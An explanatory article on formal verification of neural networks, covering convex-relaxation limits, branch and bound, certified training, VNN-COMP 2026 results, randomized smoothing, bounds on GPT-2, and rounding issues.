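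The triangle relaxation can give loose bounds even for a function as simple as max(x₁, x₂), which a network can compute with one ReLU neuron as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). For inputs between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 1, but the relaxation gives 1.5. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that no finite ReLU network for this function has exact triangle bounds on every box of inputs, so rewriting the network does not solve the problem. Their proof uses a small neighbourhood of a point where x₁ = x₂, chosen so that every neuron stays on, stays off, or switches exactly where the inputs are equal. In that neighbourhood, any such network simplifies to the one-neuron version without losing tightness, and the one-neuron version is not exact.

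The theorem concerns exact bounds, but much looser bounds are often enough for verification. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier result that every continuous function on a bounded region can be approximated by a ReLU network whose interval bounds are correct to within any chosen error. That result guarantees that such a network exists, but not that training will find it.

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) extends the barrier to multi-neuron relaxations, including the tightest method that describes each layer jointly, however large the layer. In one example, the network has two inputs between −1 and 1, and its first layer can output the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the point halfway between them, (1, 1). Any convex set that contains the first two points also contains (1, 1). The rest of the network computes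 |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| from the first layer's outputs u₁ and u₂. Over the points the first layer can actually output, the minimum of this expression is 1, but at (1, 1) it is 0, so the relaxation cannot prove any lower bound above 0. Multiplying the output by a constant makes the error as large as desired.

Describing several layers jointly removes the problem only if the relaxation covers the whole network. For a method that covers, say, 99% of the layers at once, Mao and colleagues insert layers that pass their inputs on unchanged, separating two parts of the network until no single constraint connects them. Covering every layer would give exact bounds, but computing that relaxation is no easier than solving the original verification problem.

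Mao and colleagues formalised their proofs in the proof language Lean. Unlike most of the hardness theorems, the result does not depend on an unproven conjecture such as P ≠ NP, and it holds however much computing power the method uses. It is also narrower, because it covers only methods that rely on a convex relaxation alone. Mao and colleagues conclude that a complete verifier should combine relaxations with splitting the problem into cases.

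### Branch and bound

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu et al., 2020) showed that several earlier complete methods, including Reluplex, follow the same scheme. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole problem. If the bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits the problem into cases, bounds each separately, and discards those where it proves the property. It splits the remaining cases again, and stops early if it finds a counterexample. Once every neuron in a case is stable, linear programming gives the exact answer for that case, so the method is complete.

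With the triangle relaxation, the example takes two splits:

| Case | y in this case | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| p ≤ 0 | max(0, q) | 2 | proved |
| p ≥ 0 | p + max(0, q) | 3 | split on q |
| p ≥ 0 and q ≤ 0 | p | 2 | proved |
| p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0 | p + q = 2x₁ | 2 | proved |

The proof needs only three final cases for the four activation patterns, because the first bound covers both states of the second neuron. The choice of bounding method matters even after every neuron is stable. When both neurons are active, interval propagation would still give a bound of 4, because p and q can each reach 2.

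A verifier can also split the input ranges. In the example, dividing the range of x₁ at 0 and 0.5 gives upper bounds of about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4, which again proves the property with three cases. Splitting inputs works well for networks with few of them, such as those of ACAS Xu, but an image has hundreds or thousands of pixels to split. Bunel and colleagues therefore developed a fast rule for choosing which ReLU to split next. Their methods were in some cases almost 100 times faster than earlier ones.

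The linear programs were then a bottleneck. CROWN is much faster, but it cannot fully use the conditions that define a case. After a split on p ≥ 0, it replaces max(0, p) with p, but still maximises over all inputs, including those where p is negative. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this with an adjustable parameter β ≥ 0 for each split. If y ≤ Ax + c holds in the case, then so does

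y ≤ Ax + c + βp,

because p is not negative there. For inputs outside the case, where p is negative, the extra term lowers the right-hand side. A suitable β can therefore lower the maximum over all inputs. The calculation needs no linear programming and runs on graphics processors (GPUs), and it made branch and bound up to three orders of magnitude faster.

α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2021 and 2026, combines these techniques. The α stands for the slopes λ of CROWN's lower lines. The tool improves both these slopes and the bounds of the hidden neurons by gradient ascent, and it uses β for the splits. Ladner and colleagues report that it also adds cutting planes, some of which it infers from branch and bound, and that it can pass its bounds to a mixed integer solver for smaller networks.

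In branch and bound, a looser bound takes less time per case but leaves more cases to split. Mao and colleagues proved that, under their rules for closing a case, the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more cases than a single-neuron one and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. Whether the tighter relaxation saves time depends on how much longer each bound takes to compute.

### Certified training

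Certified training makes a network easier to verify but less accurate. Ordinary training reduces the network's error on the training images, whereas certified training uses a relaxation to compute an upper bound on the worst error within ε of each image, and reduces that bound. This produces weights for which the relaxation is fairly tight. In the last row of Salman and colleagues' results, where ε = 0.3, the tightest triangle bound was within a third of a percentage point of the exact robust error, but the network misclassified 39.22% of unaltered digits, compared with 2.05% for the normally trained network of the same size.

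Training with plain intervals has consistently produced better networks than training with tighter relaxations. Baader and colleagues cite work by Nikola Jovanović and others, who attributed this to tighter relaxations producing training objectives that are harder to minimise. Baader and colleagues suggest that tighter relaxations could yield more accurate networks if someone overcame this difficulty, and Mao and colleagues propose training with multi-neuron relaxations, but both ideas remain hypotheses.

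For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six convolutional image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, and TinyImageNet, which has 200. The training method, MTL-IBP, combines interval bounds with adversarial training. Kaulen ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

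| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

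On CIFAR-10, the networks for the larger ε are about 27 percentage points less accurate than those for the smaller ε, but they cause far fewer timeouts. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks timed out. Timeouts also make the networks hard to compare. At ε = 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but if all its unresolved images were robust, its certified accuracy would be 74.61%, higher than the narrower network could reach. Nobody can say which of the two is more robust until a verifier resolves those images.

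The competition used 60 of these tasks, deliberately including many slow ones and 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, more than any other tool, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples.

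## How large the verified networks are

Verifiers have become much faster on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons and five inputs each. In 2017, Reluplex's runs on ten properties of these networks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. VNN-COMP 2026 used the same ten properties in 186 instances, each pairing one network with one specification and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Excluding start-up time, PyRAT took at most 3.3 seconds per network to prove the property about an intruder aircraft straight ahead. Reluplex had averaged about eleven minutes on the same 42 networks. Some of this gain may come from hardware, since PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU.

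Even at this size, fast bounds alone left most of the true properties unproved. Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that runs an attack and then computes CROWN bounds without splitting the problem into cases. It proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold.

### Larger networks in VNN-COMP 2026

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the competition's main track, more than any of the other 12 tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) also ranked it first of seven tools the year before. The table gives the best 2026 results for several kinds of network. ResNets are convolutional networks with connections that skip layers, and transformers are the architecture behind current language models.

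| Networks | Parameters | Specification | Solved | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | local robustness | 160 of 200 | α,β-CROWN |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | local robustness | 178 of 200 | Vibecheck |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | changes to between 1 and 150,528 input values | 18 of 18 | α,β-CROWN |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | local robustness, ε = 1/255 | 123 of 200 | α,β-CROWN |
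| The same transformers | 68,000–76,000 | local robustness, ε = 1/255 | 200 of 200 | ACT |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | output above or below a threshold | 32 of 32 | five tools |

These shares come from filtered sets of images and would probably be higher on ordinary, unfiltered ones. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the ResNet and transformer benchmarks and removed images that basic CROWN bounds could already prove robust, so SuperSimple proved none of the ResNet properties. For the transformers, the team also removed images for which a strong attack found a counterexample.

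VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but its specifications vary greatly in difficulty. If only one input value can change, the input set is a line segment, however many parameters the network has, and most neurons probably never switch between active and inactive. α,β-CROWN needed less than 30 seconds for each of 15 specifications and more than 1,000 seconds for each of the other three. PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved only the 15 quick ones.

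The size of ε matters as much as the number of pixels, because when ε is small enough, the whole input set usually lies inside a single linear region. Ladner and colleagues don't report ε. Their result therefore shows that a verifier can process a network with 138 million parameters, but not that VGG-16 withstands changes of any particular size. It also doesn't give a certified accuracy, because it covers 18 selected specifications rather than a whole test set.

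Parameter count is also misleading for the lattice networks. The largest has 67 million parameters, but many are zero and the network has only two inputs. Five tools solved every instance.

The vision transformers have less than a thousandth of VGG-16's parameters, yet α,β-CROWN resolved only 123 of their 200 instances. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 as proved, typically in about a second each. That result needs confirmation, so 123 is the better-supported figure for now. The benchmark has few if any instances with counterexamples, so the competition would rarely catch a tool that wrongly reported "holds", and the benchmark's proposers warn that it may not reveal unsound answers. On the CIFAR-100 networks, ACT proved 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. The organisers also penalised ten of ACT's answers on two other benchmarks.

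Vibecheck came second in both of the competition's tracks. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It solved 3,108 instances in the main track, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and received no penalties. It mostly combines established techniques, such as bound propagation, mixed integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. AI tools have evidently made it much easier to build a competitive verifier, but Vibecheck has not extended the range of networks that verifiers can handle. It solved 16 of the 18 VGG-16 instances and 111 of the 200 transformer instances.

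### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with much larger networks, but it gives a probabilistic guarantee, and about a different classifier. Starting from an ordinary classifier f, it defines a smoothed classifier g. Given an image x, g returns the label that f most often assigns to copies of x with random Gaussian noise added to every pixel. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and f gives the winning label with probability p, which is more than one half. Then g's answer stays the same for every change to x whose Euclidean length is less than

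R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it by running f on, say, 100,000 noisy copies of the input. This gives a lower limit on p that is correct with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. The method uses only the outputs of f, so unstable neurons and loose bounds do not affect it, and the computation required is that of running the network many times.

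Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter used this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) to reach a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet for changes of length up to 0.5. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over all 150,528 input values alters each by 0.0013, about a third of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, but it can be much more visible if it is concentrated on a single pixel. The guarantee covers g but not f, which may still have counterexamples close to x.

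Two of the tools in VNN-COMP 2026, NNV and n2v, offer another statistical method, based on conformal prediction. NNV's developers note that this method scales better to large networks and input sets but provides only probabilistic guarantees.

### Proofs about GPT-2

The largest language models are far bigger than VGG-16. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the French company Mistral had released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Research on verifying language models has used much smaller models.

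*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a list of numbers called an embedding. The paper's specifications allow every number in these embeddings to change by up to ε. Many of the properties concern attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on the others.

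Earlier research identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that respond to repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences with a repeated name. With ε = 0.0005, they proved for all 60 sentences that one head keeps giving the most weight to the same token. For the other head, they could prove this for only one sentence.

Deeper layers require an approximation. Zhang and colleagues replace the preceding layers with a linear function that matches them at the original input, and add a remainder to cover the error. Their formula for a strict limit on this error is very loose. On a small four-layer transformer, it gave a limit at least 75 times as large as an estimate from sampled inputs. For their results on all of GPT-2, they therefore measure the error at sampled inputs and multiply it by 2.0.

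They describe all their results as sound and report that attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests. But doubling the largest error found in a sample does not give a guaranteed upper limit, because the error at some other input could exceed it. The results for the whole network are therefore well-tested estimates rather than proofs in the strict sense. This objection doesn't apply to the first-layer results, which do not use the sampled error.

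The input sets are also very small. By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token, so each set contains many slightly altered embeddings but only one actual text, the original. They also tried GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, on inputs that correspond to eight tokens. This took about 2,700 seconds per sample and certified 41.1% of cases, while attacks showed that the property holds in at most 90.9%.

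Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verified parts of GPT-2 one layer at a time. Interpretability researchers often replace part of a model with a simpler network whose neurons are easier to label, and Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far the replacement's output can differ from the original's. They explain that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model, so instead of carrying the input set through all the earlier layers, they constructed a separate set at each layer from the values that altered inputs produce there. Each proof holds for every point in its set, but the set may not contain everything that the original input set could produce.

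### Memory

Hardware explains part of the gap between these results and the largest models. The competition offered at most 24 GB of GPU memory in both 2025 and 2026 (Kaulen et al.; Ladner et al.). At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Large 4 alone would fill more than 80 24 GB GPUs.

Linear bounds take up much more memory than the weights when the input is long, because each neuron's bound has one coefficient for every input value. GPT-2 small represents a token with 768 numbers, and the feed-forward part of each layer has 3,072 neurons per token. For eight tokens, one linear bound for each of these neurons in a single layer requires 24,576 × 6,144 coefficients, or about 0.6 GB at four bytes each. For 1,000 tokens, the bounds would require about 9.4 TB, because the numbers of neurons and input values both grow with the length of the text.

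A verifier can compute such a table in pieces or split it among several GPUs. This gets around the memory limit but requires the same amount of computation. Interval bounds need only two numbers per neuron, but they loosen quickly with depth.

### Attention and softmax

Transformers would be hard to verify even with unlimited memory, because attention makes bounds looser. An attention head computes each token's score by multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose both equal x, which lies between −1 and 1. Their product is x², which is never negative, but interval arithmetic treats the two quantities as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1.

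A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Bounds on the individual weights do not enforce this sum. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the first weight lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. These ranges alone would allow the first two weights to both be 0.5. But since the weights add up to 1, and the first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, the second can be at most 0.3, so the first is always the largest.

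Splitting into cases also helps less with products and softmax than with ReLUs. One split is enough to represent a ReLU exactly, but products and softmax are still curved within each case, so more splits reduce the error without eliminating it.

The competition's vision transformers avoid some of these difficulties. They have only two or three layers with three attention heads each. Their designers also used batch normalization, which rescales values by fixed amounts after training, instead of layer normalization, which rescales them by an amount that depends on the input.

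### The number of possible texts

A small box around one picture is a reasonable set of allowed inputs for images, but text has no obvious equivalent. GPT-2's vocabulary contains 50,257 tokens, so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ sequences of eight tokens. Even a 20-word sentence with five acceptable choices for each word has about 10¹⁴ versions.

Ladner and Althoff avoid listing every combination of synonyms. For each token, they take the smallest convex set that contains the embeddings of all its synonyms and let the token vary within that set. This covers all the combinations but also includes embeddings that correspond to no word, so a verifier may fail to prove a property that holds for every real sentence.

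In other cases the property is false. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2's predicted next token changed 21% of the time.

### Missing specifications

Many of the properties that people want from language models have no formal specification. To prove that a model is harmless, a verifier would need precise definitions of a set X of prompts and a set Y of harmless answers, but no such definition of Y exists. Honesty is even harder to specify because it depends on how an answer relates to the facts or to the model's own information, not only on the answer's wording.

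VNN-LIB 2.0, the specification format that the competition introduced in 2026, can describe properties that involve several networks or several runs of one network, so the notation is not the obstacle. A developer could train a second network to recognise harmful answers and try to prove that it never flags the first network's output. The proof would be only as reliable as the second network, which may misjudge some answers.

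The competition's safeNLP benchmark covers a narrower task, sentence classification. It includes one classifier that recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and another for medical questions. Sentence-BERT, a larger language model, first turns each sentence into numbers, which a network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies. The specification requires this network to give the same classification throughout a box that contains the numerical versions of a sentence and its generated paraphrases.

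α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 instances, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Each proof covers every point in its box, but only for the small classifier. Whether a new paraphrase falls inside the box depends on Sentence-BERT, which the verifier does not examine.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Verifiers usually model networks with real numbers and so ignore rounding. Rounding makes a result depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point numbers, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0 because 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. The same network can therefore produce slightly different outputs on machines that add numbers in different orders.

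Rounding also affects the verifier. A tool that computes an upper bound with ordinary rounding may report a value slightly below the true maximum. Rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down at every step prevents this. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding on a CPU, but they do not make the same claim for GPUs, which it uses for larger networks.

A correct proof for the real-number network applies to the network as it runs only if the output stays far enough inside Y that rounding errors cannot push it out. Large language models often run with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which makes each rounding error larger, and the errors can accumulate over many layers.

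Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that met the specification only to within a small tolerance. As a result, one tool could prove a property while another found a counterexample to it, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to lie exactly within X and ran the network on them in a fixed software environment. If the output came within 0.0001 of breaking the property, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earned full points, but its answer no longer counted against tools that had reported "holds".
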